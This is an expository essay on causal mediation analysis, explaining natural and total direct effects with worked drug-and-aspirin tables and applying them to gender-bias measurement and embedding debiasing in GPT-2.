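# The total direct effect as a measure of gender bias in language models, and whether reducing it leaves task performance intact

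## How a language model comes to favour "he" or "she"

The total direct effect is a quantity from causal mediation analysis, the branch of statistics concerned with how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Does Debiasing Inevitably Degrade the Model Performance*, used the term for the part of a language model's gender bias that comes from how the model represents individual words. They ran their experiments on GPT-2, a family of four English-language models that OpenAI released in 2019.

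A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. "Gender bias" can mean many things, but most work on this topic uses the term in a narrow sense. If a text mentions a nurse without indicating whether the nurse is a man or a woman, and the model gives "she" a much higher probability than "he", the model has a gender bias about nurses. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) uses the prompt "The nurse said that" as its running example, which is short enough to follow through the whole computation.

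### From four words to a list of probabilities

GPT-2 first cuts text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary. Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* and built its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens with byte pair encoding. This procedure starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together, so a common word ends up as one token and a rare word as several. "Nurse" is one token. "Jeweler" is two, and its second token is also the second token of "entertainer", so editing the tokens of "jeweler" also changes "entertainer" a little.

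The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. This row, called the token embedding, is a list of 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 1,600 in the largest. The smallest model's table works out to about 38.6 million numbers, roughly a third of the 117 million parameters that Radford and colleagues give for the whole model. The row for "nurse" is the same whether the text is about a hospital or a nurse shark. The model adds a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position. Up to this point, the other words in the prompt have not influenced "nurse".

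They come in through the transformer layers, of which the smallest GPT-2 has 12 and the largest 48. In the account of Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, each position in the text has its own running list of numbers. The list starts out as the embedding, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two main parts. The first is attention, which brings in information from the current and earlier positions. In simplified form, its output at position i is

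a_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} α_ij x_j,

where x_j is the list at position j and the weights α_ij sum to one. The weight is large where the two positions match well, by a measure of matching that the model has learned. The second part is a feedforward network, which processes each position separately.

For this prompt, the model predicts the next word from the last position, "that". The embedding of "that" contains nothing about nurses, so attention has to carry any information the model uses about the nurse from the second word to the fourth.

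After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list at "that" by another matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Jurafsky and Martin note that this last matrix is usually the transpose of the embedding matrix. In such a model, changing the embedding of "nurse" changes both how the model handles the word as input and how likely the model is to produce it.

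### The pronoun share

After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, according to Vig and colleagues. The other 74.5% goes to words that are neither. Liu and colleagues divide that remainder out and keep only the balance between the two pronouns:

pronoun share = p(he) / (p(he) + p(she)).

For the nurse, the share is 3.1 / (3.1 + 22.4), or 0.12. A share of 0.5 would mean the two pronouns are equally likely. Vig and colleagues use the ratio instead, 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. Each number can be calculated from the other, but the share stays between 0 and 1, while the ratio can become very large.

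For "The man said that", the published probabilities are 31.5% for "he" and 2.4% for "she", which gives a share of 0.93. The share is below 1 even though "man" is a gendered word, because "she" could refer to a woman the man is talking about. In the nurse sentence, "she" could likewise refer to a patient. A single share therefore measures only indirectly what the model associates with an occupation. The unbiased value of 0.5 is a norm that researchers adopt, not an estimate of how many nurses are men.

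The words around the occupation also matter. Vig and colleagues put "woman" into 17 templates, short texts with a slot for the occupation, such as "The ___ cried because". Depending on the template, "she" was 2.5 to 45.1 times as probable as "he", so the share of "he" in the two pronouns' combined probability ranged from 0.29 down to 0.02. A reliable measurement therefore averages over many templates.

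### How the imbalance gets in

A language model acquires its gender bias in training, and a model with random parameters has almost none. Vig and colleagues showed this by replacing each occupation with "man" or "woman", whichever went against the stereotype, and measuring how much the odds of the counter-stereotypical pronoun rose. On average, the odds rose by a factor of about 113 in the trained small GPT-2 and 1.12 in a randomly initialised copy.

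During training, the model predicts each next word in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm then adjusts every parameter to make the actual next word more probable. If "she" follows mentions of nurses more often than "he" does, these adjustments accumulate and can affect two parts of the model. The embedding of "nurse" may move closer to the embeddings of "she" and "woman", and the transformer layers may learn, for example, to treat talk of caring as a cue for "she" or to default to "he" when the context offers no cue. Liu and colleagues show both routes in their causal diagram, with one arrow from the training data to the embeddings and another to the parameters of the transformer layers, which they write as K. Training rewards only accurate prediction of the next word, regardless of which part of the model holds the association.

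van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, watched the embedding route in operation. They trained a small model on about 90 million words of Wikipedia and saved copies of it along the way. Gender information gradually gathered in the embeddings, mostly in a single one of their numbers: a classifier that saw only that number could tell male from female words with about 90% accuracy, against about 93% for one that saw the full embedding. Over the same period the embeddings of 54 occupation words moved apart along the gender axis. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the training text, showed a female association earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times. The authors suspect that word counts explain the difference.

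They then removed gender information from the embeddings and left the rest of the network alone. This reduced bias in a later test of sentence similarity, so the embeddings were a cause of the biased behaviour in this model. But the model was an LSTM, an older architecture than the transformer, and tiny by current standards. In GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found the strongest effects of individual neurons in the embeddings and the first layer. The attention heads (the separate attention units inside a layer) with the largest effects were in the middle of the network, so both the early neurons and these heads seem to contribute to the bias.

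Other researchers have changed the training text. For *Pythia* (2023), a suite of models with fully public training data, the developers returned four models to a point 7% before the end of training and finished training them on the same text, with every masculine pronoun replaced by a feminine one. The largest of the four, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from a stereotyped bias to an anti-stereotyped one. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) was more selective, swapping the gender of pronouns only in documents that mention the professions under test. This also reduced the bias, but the results show that pronouns appearing near profession words are not its only cause.

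The training task also has some influence. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compared models trained on the same data, some to predict the next word and others to fill in blanks. The blank-filling models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. Male bias was strong in both types but slightly higher in the next-word models, and among these the larger ones used "he" less. The test had equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, so its choice of occupations does not explain the surplus of male pronouns. These are recent open models, so the problem has clearly persisted since GPT-2.

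### Ways to reduce it

Debiasing is any change to a model that aims to reduce a measured social bias. The methods differ mainly in what they change.

One approach changes the training data. Researchers copy sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged, so that doctors are women as often as men, and train the model on the balanced text. A second approach finds a gender direction in the model's internal representations and removes it. SentenceDebias finds that direction by comparing sentences that differ only in a gendered word, then subtracts it from every representation. INLP, short for iterative nullspace projection, trains a simple classifier to predict gender, removes whatever the classifier relied on, and repeats. A third approach adds a penalty to the training objective for treating male and female words differently. A fourth edits a chosen set of parameters and freezes the others. DAMP,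 the method of Liu and colleagues, does this by editing the embeddings of occupation words and leaving the transformer layers unchanged.

### How to tell whether a model got worse

Checking a debiased model takes two kinds of test, one for bias and one for everything else. Four tests come up again and again.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}) ),

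the exponential of the average surprise per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and each doubling corresponds to one more bit of error per token. A good result for a debiasing method is a perplexity close to that of the original model.

Perplexity figures can be compared safely only within one paper. On WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, Radford and colleagues reported 29.41 for the smallest GPT-2. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, got 30.16 on a tenth of the collection, and Liu and colleagues got 25.17. Differences in how the text was prepared and which units were counted probably explain most of the spread.

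GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is positive. Researchers usually report the average score, where higher is better; the smallest GPT-2 gets about 73. But they normally train a model further on each task before testing it, and Meade and colleagues suspect that this extra training lets the model relearn what it lost in debiasing. If they are right, an unchanged GLUE score is fairly weak evidence that a debiasing method did no harm.

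StereoSet tests for bias and competence together. Each item offers three ways to complete a sentence, one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one meaningless. For "our housekeeper is ___" the options are "Mexican", "American" and "computer". The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of items on which the model rates a meaningful option above the meaningless one, ideally 100. The stereotype score (ss) is the percentage on which it rates the stereotyped option above the anti-stereotyped one, ideally 50. The icat score combines them:

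icat = lms × min(ss, 100 − ss) / 50.

Liu and colleagues print the second term as 10 − ss, evidently a misprint, since most of their scores fit 100 − ss. A model with an lms of 90 and an ss of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50, or 72. A perfect model gets 100, and one that always picks the stereotype gets 0.

The combination is needed because, as Meade and colleagues point out, a model that answers at random has a perfect stereotype score (ss) of 50, so a debiasing method can improve the score simply by breaking the model. Even a working model that scores 50 may still have bias that this test did not detect.

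SEAT, the Sentence Encoder Association Test, measures bias in a model's internal representations rather than its predictions. It puts two sets of gendered words and two sets of words for concepts, such as career and family, into bland sentences like "this is a ___". For each concept sentence, it computes the average similarity to the male sentences minus the average similarity to the female ones. The final score is the difference between the two concept groups on this measure, divided by a standard deviation. Zero means no association, and a negative score means an association in the reverse direction.

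Meade and colleagues ran six gender versions of SEAT on the smallest GPT-2 model before any debiasing, and none showed a statistically significant bias. The average effect size was 0.113, compared with 0.620 for BERT, another widely studied model. Yet the same GPT-2 model's pronoun odds shift about 113-fold in the test by Vig and colleagues. A method that brings GPT-2's SEAT score closer to zero has not achieved much, because the score was already low.

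Debiased models have often done worse on such tests than the originals, especially at predicting text. Liu and colleagues argue that this doesn't have to happen, as long as the method corrects only the bias that comes from the embeddings.

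## Total, direct and indirect effects, and why there are two direct effects

Liu and colleagues used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of a model's bias comes from its embeddings. Epidemiologists and computer scientists developed the method's definitions for questions about drugs and hiring, where those definitions are easier to follow than in a language model.

### A drug, a headache and an aspirin

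*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates the two kinds of effect with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease or may make the drug work better or worse. The drug therefore affects recovery both through aspirin and by a route that bypasses it. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable between a cause and an outcome that transmits part of the effect.

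An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. In a randomised trial, a coin toss decides who gets the drug, regardless of the patient's wishes or health. A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had under an intervention that did not take place, such as the amount of aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if given the drug.

Which effect matters depends on the decision. A health service considering the drug, with people's aspirin habits as they are, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to recommend aspirin during treatment needs the drug's effect with aspirin and its effect without. A manufacturer trying to get rid of the headache wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer led anyone to take aspirin.

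The direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs. Pearl cites the example of a birth-control pill that may cause thrombosis but also prevents pregnancy, which itself makes thrombosis more likely. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant. It could be close to zero in one population and large in another, even if the biology is the same. The pill's direct effect is more likely to carry over to other populations.

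### The definitions

Let X be 1 if a patient gets the drug and 0 otherwise, let M be the patient's aspirin intake, and let Y be recovery. M(1) is the aspirin a patient would take with the drug, and M(0) is the aspirin the same patient would take without it. Y(x, m) is the recovery rate when an intervention sets X to x and M to m.

The total effect (TE) is the whole change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream may respond:

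TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

For a direct effect, the cause changes and the mediator does not. As Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, point out, the various definitions differ in what they take "unchanged" to mean. The simplest option is to choose one value m for everybody, which gives the controlled direct effect:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m).

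Each value of m has its own controlled direct effect. The doctor in Pearl's example would want two, one for patients who take aspirin and one for patients who don't.

The natural direct effect (NDE) leaves each patient at the aspirin intake that he or she would have without the drug:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)).

Someone who takes aspirin every day for a bad back keeps taking it, and someone who never takes it still doesn't. This is the effect the manufacturer wants to measure, because a version of the drug that didn't cause headaches would not change people's other reasons for taking aspirin.

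It is equally possible to hold each patient at the intake he or she would have with the drug. That gives the total direct effect (TDE):

TDE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)).

For the natural indirect effect (NIE), the mediator moves and the cause stays where it was. The doctor withholds the drug, but gives each patient the aspirin that he or she would have taken on it:

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)).

The same movement of the mediator with the drug present is the total indirect effect (TIE):

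TIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

An indirect effect has no controlled version. Fixing aspirin blocks the route through aspirin, but as Pearl notes, the direct route contains no variable that one could fix to block it.

Verbal definitions often do not show that there are two direct effects. *Causal mediation analysis*, a 2025 guide for practice and policy, describes the natural direct effect (NDE) as the effect through pathways that do not involve the mediator. That description fits the total direct effect (TDE) equally well.

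### One table, two answers

Suppose that nobody takes aspirin without the drug and everybody takes it with the drug. The recovery rates below are invented.

| | Aspirin as without the drug (none) | Aspirin as with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Drug | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Only two of these cells occur in practice, 0.50 for untreated patients and 0.80 for treated ones. The total effect is the difference, 0.30.

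Direct effects are differences within a column. In the left column the drug raises recovery from 0.50 to 0.60, so the NDE is 0.10. In the right column it raises recovery from 0.55 to 0.80, so the TDE is 0.25. Indirect effects are differences within a row. The NIE is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, and the TIE is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

The rise from 0.50 to 0.80 can be split into two steps in either order. Adding the drug first and the aspirin second gives 0.10 + 0.20, or NDE + TIE. Adding the aspirin first and the drug second gives 0.05 + 0.25, or NIE + TDE. Both sums equal the total effect of 0.30, but the direct route accounts for a third of it in the first order and five sixths in the second.

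The discrepancy comes from the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither the drug nor the aspirin would produce alone:

0.80 − 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.50 = 0.15.

The effect of whichever change is made last includes this 0.15. It is the difference between the two direct effects (0.25 − 0.10) and also between the two indirect effects (0.20 − 0.05). Adding NDE and NIE leaves out the interaction and gives only 0.15, while adding TDE and TIE counts it twice and gives 0.45.

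A simple equation shows when the two direct effects agree. Suppose that the average outcome is

Y = a + bX + cM + dXM,

and that the drug raises the average value of the mediator from M₀ to M₁. Then

NDE = b + d M₀

TDE = b + d M₁

TDE − NDE = d (M₁ − M₀).

The table corresponds to a = 0.50, b = 0.10, c = 0.05 and d = 0.15, with M₀ = 0 and M₁ = 1. The difference is zero if the cause and the mediator do not interact (d = 0) or if the cause does not change the mediator (M₁ = M₀). In a purely linear model, d is zero and the two direct effects are equal, which is why the older social-science literature, which used linear models, could refer to "the" direct effect. Language models are far from linear, so their two direct effects can differ.

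Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The NDE is zero for this patient because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the NIE is zero too, yet the patient recovers on the drug. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a similar example from a book by Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks the disease together with them. In both cases the entire effect is interaction. The TDE counts all of it as direct, even though the drug would not work without the mediator.

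### From Pearl's theorem to the total direct effect

Pearl's paper does not use the name "total direct effect", but it contains the quantity. Theorem 3 relates the effects of a change from 0 to 1 to those of the reverse change, from 1 to 0:

TE(0→1) = NIE(0→1) − NDE(1→0).

The last term is the natural direct effect of taking the drug away. A natural direct effect always leaves the mediator at its value from before the change. When the change starts from 1, that value is M(1), so

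NDE(1→0) = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(1)).

In the example this is 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25. Reversing the sign gives Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)), which is the TDE, and the theorem becomes

TE = NIE + TDE.

Adding the two definitions confirms this, because Y(0, M(1)) cancels, leaving Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), the total effect. The theorem also has a mirror image, TE(0→1) = NDE(0→1) − NIE(1→0), which gives TE = NDE + TIE by the same steps.

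Pearl calls these relationships strange, but shows that they reduce to the familiar "direct plus indirect" in linear models, because reversing a change there only flips the sign of its effect. In the aspirin table, adding the drug without aspirin gains 0.10 but removing it with aspirin loses 0.25, so that formula fails.

### Pure, total and natural

The two pairs of effects are older than Pearl's paper. Robins and Greenland (1992) introduced them in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, where they distinguished "pure" from "total" effects. Pearl adopted their pure direct effect and renamed it "natural". Many later authors call both versions natural. For example, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) write of a pure and a total natural direct effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. So a reader who meets "natural direct effect" in a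 paper should check the value at which the mediator is held.

In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele gave the interaction its own term by splitting the total effect into the NDE, the NIE and a "mediated interaction". In the example, these are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the mediated interaction as the change in the cause's effect when the mediator moves from M(0) to M(1), which equals TDE − NDE.

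A year later VanderWeele split the NDE as well, which produced a four-way decomposition. To see the point of it, suppose that 20% of patients take aspirin even without the drug and 80% take it with the drug. The recovery rates stay as in the table, with the columns now standing for no aspirin and aspirin, and how well the drug works in a patient has nothing to do with his or her aspirin habits. The total effect is now 0.25, and it has these parts:

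| Component | Calculation | Value | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect without aspirin | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 | NDE and TDE |
| Reference interaction | 0.15 × 0.20 | 0.03 | NDE and TDE |
| Mediated interaction | 0.15 × (0.80 − 0.20) | 0.09 | TDE only |
| Pure indirect effect (NIE) | 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.20) | 0.03 | neither |

The reference interaction comes from the 20% of patients who would have taken aspirin anyway. The drug works better in them, though it didn't change their aspirin intake. The mediated interaction comes from the additional 60% who take aspirin because of the drug. Adding up the rows gives an NDE of 0.13 and a TDE of 0.22. The "pure" direct effect (the NDE) therefore still includes the reference interaction and leaves out only the interaction that arises because the cause changed the mediator.

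VanderWeele applied the method to genetic variants that make lung cancer more likely, with cigarettes per day as the mediator. People with two copies of the variant had about 1.77 times the risk of people with none. The reference interaction accounted for 0.42 of the additional 0.77. The mediated interaction accounted for only 0.034, because the variants hardly changed how much people smoked. The published components add up to an NDE of 0.72 and a TDE of about 0.75, so the two direct effects were nearly equal even though interaction was the largest component.

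The estimate depends on how well cigarettes per day measures smoking. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, doubt that it does so well, since smokers also differ in other ways, such as how long they have smoked. They warn that errors in measuring a mediator can make the indirect effect look too small and the direct effect too large. If the variants influence smoking in ways that the daily count misses, part of the effect counted as direct actually runs through smoking.

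Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, complain that statisticians often treat the mediated interaction as a nuisance. They use three hypothetical examples to argue that it can be useful to clinicians.

### A comparison nobody can observe

Both direct effects contain a term that mixes two situations. The NDE uses Y(1, M(0)), the recovery of patients who get the drug but take aspirin as they would have without it. The TDE uses the reverse, Y(0, M(1)). An ordinary trial shows M(0) for one group and M(1) for the other, but never both for the same person at the same moment.

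*Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes what a direct measurement would require. The researcher would withhold the treatment, record the mediator, return the patient to the original state, and then give the treatment while setting the mediator to the recorded value. Returning a patient to the original state is usually impossible, most obviously if the outcome is death. Robins and Greenland had already shown that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same patients go through both conditions one after the other, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

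Pearl found assumptions under which ordinary data are enough. In the simplest case, where nothing else influences both the mediator and the outcome, the NDE is a weighted average of controlled direct effects:

NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] P(M = m | X = 0).

The bracket is the drug's effect among patients with aspirin intake m, and the weight is how common that intake is without the drug. Replacing the weight with P(M = m | X = 1) gives the TDE. With the percentages above, the drug's effect is 0.10 without aspirin and 0.25 with it. Weighting these effects by 80% and 20% gives 0.13, and by 20% and 80% gives 0.22, the same values as before.

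The formula requires that a patient's aspirin intake without the drug be independent of how the patient would fare on the drug at a given intake. Robins and Richardson object that no randomised experiment on the drug and the aspirin could refute this, because no patient can be both on and off the drug at the same time. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) reports that a thought experiment of Pearl's led to a way around the problem, which is to define direct effects through interventions that somebody could carry out.

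Suppose a treatment has two parts, one that affects the outcome only through the mediator and one that has no influence on the mediator. Pearl's drug would fit this description if one ingredient caused the headache and another fought the disease. A trial of the disease-fighting ingredient against no treatment would then measure the natural direct effect (NDE). A trial of the full drug against the headache ingredient alone would measure the total direct effect (TDE).

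This is much easier with a computer program, because researchers can restore its original state exactly. In mediation analysis on GPT-2, they run the same input twice and copy an internal value from one run into the other.

### Direct effects and discrimination

In discrimination law, too, the total effect is the wrong quantity to measure. Suppose an employer hires fewer women than men. Part of the gap may run through qualifications if, for example, male applicants have more years of experience. In the disputes Pearl has in mind, the employer has to show that sex does not directly influence the hiring decision. The parties do not argue about how sex affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

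Pearl quotes a 1996 ruling by a US federal appeals court, *Carson versus Bethlehem Steel*. The court's central question was whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, sex, age and so on, and "everything else had been the same". This is almost the definition of a direct effect, which is the effect of changing the cause while keeping the mediators fixed.

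With X = 0 for men, X = 1 for women and M for qualifications, the NDE is the expected change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The NIE is the expected change in men's hiring rate if men had the qualifications of women but employers still treated them as men. The TDE is the rate at which employers hire women minus the rate at which they would hire the same women, with the same qualifications, if they treated them as men.

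Pearl translates the ruling into the NDE. This fits a male employee, who keeps his own qualifications while the court imagines him as a woman. If the employee is a woman, "everything else" means her qualifications, so the ruling's comparison corresponds to the TDE. The two effects can differ considerably. For example, an employer might treat men and women with modest qualifications alike but prefer men among the highly qualified. If the women who apply are better qualified on average, the TDE will show more discrimination than the NDE.

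A direct effect can be zero even when the total effect is large, for example if schools or earlier employers held women back and the present employer looks only at the resulting CVs. It is also unclear what it would mean to intervene on someone's sex. Pearce and Vandenbroucke observe that VanderWeele's book on these methods, which ties causes to possible interventions, does not discuss gender, though it uses race and ethnicity in examples. They find it questionable to look for the mediators of something whose effect one supposedly cannot estimate. This objection applies less to hiring, because one can intervene on what the employer knows. As Pearl notes, a ban on asking applicants about their gender would block the direct path, provided the employer has no other way of finding out.

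### What the choice assigns to the direct route

Daniel and colleagues call the choice between the two direct effects somewhat arbitrary in many contexts, since it only decides whether the mediated interaction counts as direct or indirect. VanderWeele leans towards the NDE for questions about mediation because this interaction arises only if the cause changes the mediator, so it is arguably part of what the mediator transmits. Daniel and colleagues add that when X = 0 is the standard treatment and X = 1 is a new one, effects that hold everything else at the standard level are the easiest to interpret.

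The case for the TDE is strongest when the cause has already had its effect and someone wants to undo part of it. In the first aspirin example, patients start at 0.80. Removing the drug's direct contribution while leaving the aspirin as it is lowers this to 0.55. The TDE is this loss of 0.25, which the NDE of 0.10 would underestimate.

The mediator still matters considerably when the TDE is 0.25 out of a total effect of 0.30. Removing only the aspirin and keeping the drug takes patients from 0.80 to 0.60, a loss of 0.20. The two losses, 0.25 and 0.20, add up to more than the total effect because each includes the interaction.

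One could also average the two direct effects. Daniel and colleagues propose summary effects that average over all valid decompositions, and applying the same idea to a single mediator would give a direct effect of 0.175 and an indirect effect of 0.125. Averaging becomes more attractive with more mediators, because there are more decompositions to choose from. With two mediators, one of which affects the other, they count 24 valid ways to divide up a total effect.

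Liu and colleagues use the TDE, treating the embeddings as the direct route and the transformer layers as the mediator. Any bias that arises only when biased embeddings and biased layers act together therefore counts as bias from the embeddings.

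## Mediation analysis applied to gender bias inside GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to look for gender bias inside GPT-2 two years before Liu and colleagues released their preprint. They set the problem up differently. Their cause is an edit to the text, such as replacing "nurse" with "man", and their outcome is a ratio of two probabilities. The mediator is the part of the network they examine, either an attention head or a neuron (their term for one of the numbers in a token's running list).

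### One sentence, run twice

The outcome y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For a nurse this is p(he) / p(she). For a doctor, the edit inserts "woman" and the ratio is the other way up. The total effect is the proportional change in y:

TE = y(after the edit) / y(before the edit) − 1.

"The nurse said that" gives a ratio of 0.14, and "The man said that" gives 31.5 / 2.4, or 13.1. The total effect is therefore 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 = 92.6. (Without rounding the ratios first, it comes to 93.8.)

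Vig and colleagues chose a proportional measure because y varies so much from one sentence to the next. But a ratio has no upper limit, so a few extreme sentences can dominate an average. The same edit changes the pronoun share by only 0.81. Vig and colleagues repeated their main analyses with three other measures, including one that scales the two probabilities to add up to one, as the pronoun share does. The overall patterns stayed much the same.

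To isolate a single neuron's effect, they mix the two runs. They record the neuron's value at "man" in the edited sentence, then run the original sentence with that value pasted in at "nurse". The resulting change in y is the neuron's natural indirect effect (NIE). For the natural direct effect (NDE), they run the edited sentence and paste in the neuron's original value from "nurse". Later researchers usually call this technique activation patching.

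Here the "patient" is a sentence, and a trained network gives the same probabilities each time it processes that sentence. Researchers can therefore directly measure the mixed comparison that no drug trial can observe, without the untestable assumption that Robins and Richardson object to. Some uncertainty remains because the averages depend on which sentences the researcher picks, and because a mixed run puts the network in a state that no real text would produce, with one neuron responding to "man" and the rest to "nurse".

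### The test sentences and the size of the effect

The main dataset combines the 17 templates with 169 professions into 2,873 sentences. Vig and colleagues kept only professions that GPT-2 represents as one token. They classified 130 of the professions as male, 29 as female and 10 as neutral. They excluded words that are gendered by definition, such as "nun" and "policeman", from the total effects.

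The other two datasets, Winobias and Winogender, contain sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In one example, the prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the model scores two continuations: "was caring", which suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming", which suggests that "she" is the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the mediators are the weights each attention head puts on the earlier words when the model processes the pronoun.

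| GPT-2 model | Parameters (millions) | TE, professions | TE, Winobias | TE, Winogender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, random parameters | 117 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Distilled | 82 | 130.9 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Small | 117 | 112.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Medium | 345 | 115.9 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Large | 774 | 96.9 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| XL | 1,558 | 225.2 | 1.05 | 0.34 |

The first row is the untrained control. On the pronoun puzzles, the effect mostly grows with model size and then levels off. On the professions, the effect follows no steady trend, though it is by far the largest in the largest model.

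The puzzle figures come from filtered data. Vig and colleagues removed sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. For the small model, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and raised the effect from 0.115 to 0.249. Without the filter, the XL model's effect is 0.66, still much larger than the small model's.

They also split the professions by stereotype and report larger effects for female professions than for male ones (129 versus 15 in the small model). They suggest that stereotypes about women's jobs are stronger. But the labels may be reversed. The published overall averages imply that the "female" group supplies 81% to 85% of the sentences, depending on the model (calculated from the published figures), yet only 29 of the 169 professions are stereotypically female. "Female" may instead refer to the word that the edit inserts.

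The model's associations resemble human ones to some extent. The logarithm of the total effect correlates at 0.35 to 0.45 with crowdsourced ratings of how gendered each profession is.

### A few neurons and a few heads

Only a small part of the network is needed to reproduce the total effect. Vig and colleagues ranked the small model's neurons by their individual indirect effects and pasted in the values of the top ones together, adding 96 at a time. About 4% of the neurons (roughly 400, counting 768 each for the embedding and the 12 layers) were enough to match the effect of pasting in all of them. The embedding and first layer held 57% of these top neurons, but 15% of all neurons by the same count. Most of the other neurons contributed little, and many reduced the effect.

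The attention experiments used Winobias. The small model has 144 heads, and changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing all 144. A greedy search found these 10 by adding, at each step, the head that most increased the joint effect. The first six it selected were in layers 4 and 5, counting from zero. In the nurse-and-farmer example, one of the strongest heads attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after that candidate, and a third to the other candidate. In other GPT-2 sizes, 4% to 8% of the heads were also enough, depending on the dataset. The untrained model had no such pattern.

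Changing all heads at once gives nearly the same indirect effect as adding up their separate effects, with a gap of 0.7% to 11.3%. The neurons have a much larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, which Vig and colleagues call synergy. In the small model, the separate effects add up to 4.0, while changing all the neurons at once gives 112.3.

Some of this synergy may come from the choice of scale. If each neuron multiplies the odds by a factor slightly above one, the factors compound. In the small model, the individual effects add up to 4.0, which would raise the odds by a factor of roughly e^4.0, or 55, about half the actual factor of 113. In the large model, they add up to 2.1, which would raise the odds by a factor of only 8, compared with an actual factor of 98. These rough calculations ignore differences between sentences, but they suggest that scale accounts for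 a good part of the synergy in the small model and little of it in the large one.

### Why the direct and indirect effects added up

For the attention heads, the total effect was close to NDE + NIE. This surprised Vig and colleagues, since in a nonlinear network the sum normally leaves out the interaction. They show that the two sides are equal if the following condition holds for every sentence, where z is the head's attention pattern:

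y(he, z_he) − y(he, z_she) = y(she, z_he) − y(she, z_she).

On the left, the text contains "he" and the attention pattern switches from its "she" version to its "he" version. On the right, the pattern makes the same switch while the text contains "she". The condition therefore requires the switch to have the same effect with either pronoun. In the terms of the aspirin example, the mediated interaction is zero. Adding y(he, z_she) − y(she, z_she), which is the NDE before scaling, to both sides gives

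y(he, z_he) − y(she, z_she) = NDE + NIE,

and dividing by y(she, z_she) turns each term into its proportional version. The same condition makes the NDE equal to the total direct effect (TDE), so the choice between the two would not matter.

Vig and colleagues checked the condition by plotting one side against the other for every head and every Winobias sentence. The best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78. The two sides agree well on average, with a fair amount of scatter around the line.

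This supports the TDE of Liu and colleagues less than it may seem to. A single head changes the output only a little, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough step. The sum was also about right when all heads changed together, but total effects on Winobias are around 1 or less, compared with about 100 or more on the professions. On the professions the equation holds trivially because, with every neuron as a mediator, the NIE is the total effect and the NDE is zero. The TDE depends on a split between the embeddings and the transformer layers, and Vig and colleagues did not test whether those two contributions add up.

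### What the embedding result means for editing embeddings

The experiment's design partly guarantees that strong neurons will be concentrated in the embedding, so finding them there is weaker evidence for debiasing embeddings alone than it first appears. "Nurse" and "man" are single tokens in the same position, so the two runs start out identical except for the 768 numbers of one embedding. Copying all 768 from one run into the other is equivalent to editing the text, so it reproduces the total effect exactly.

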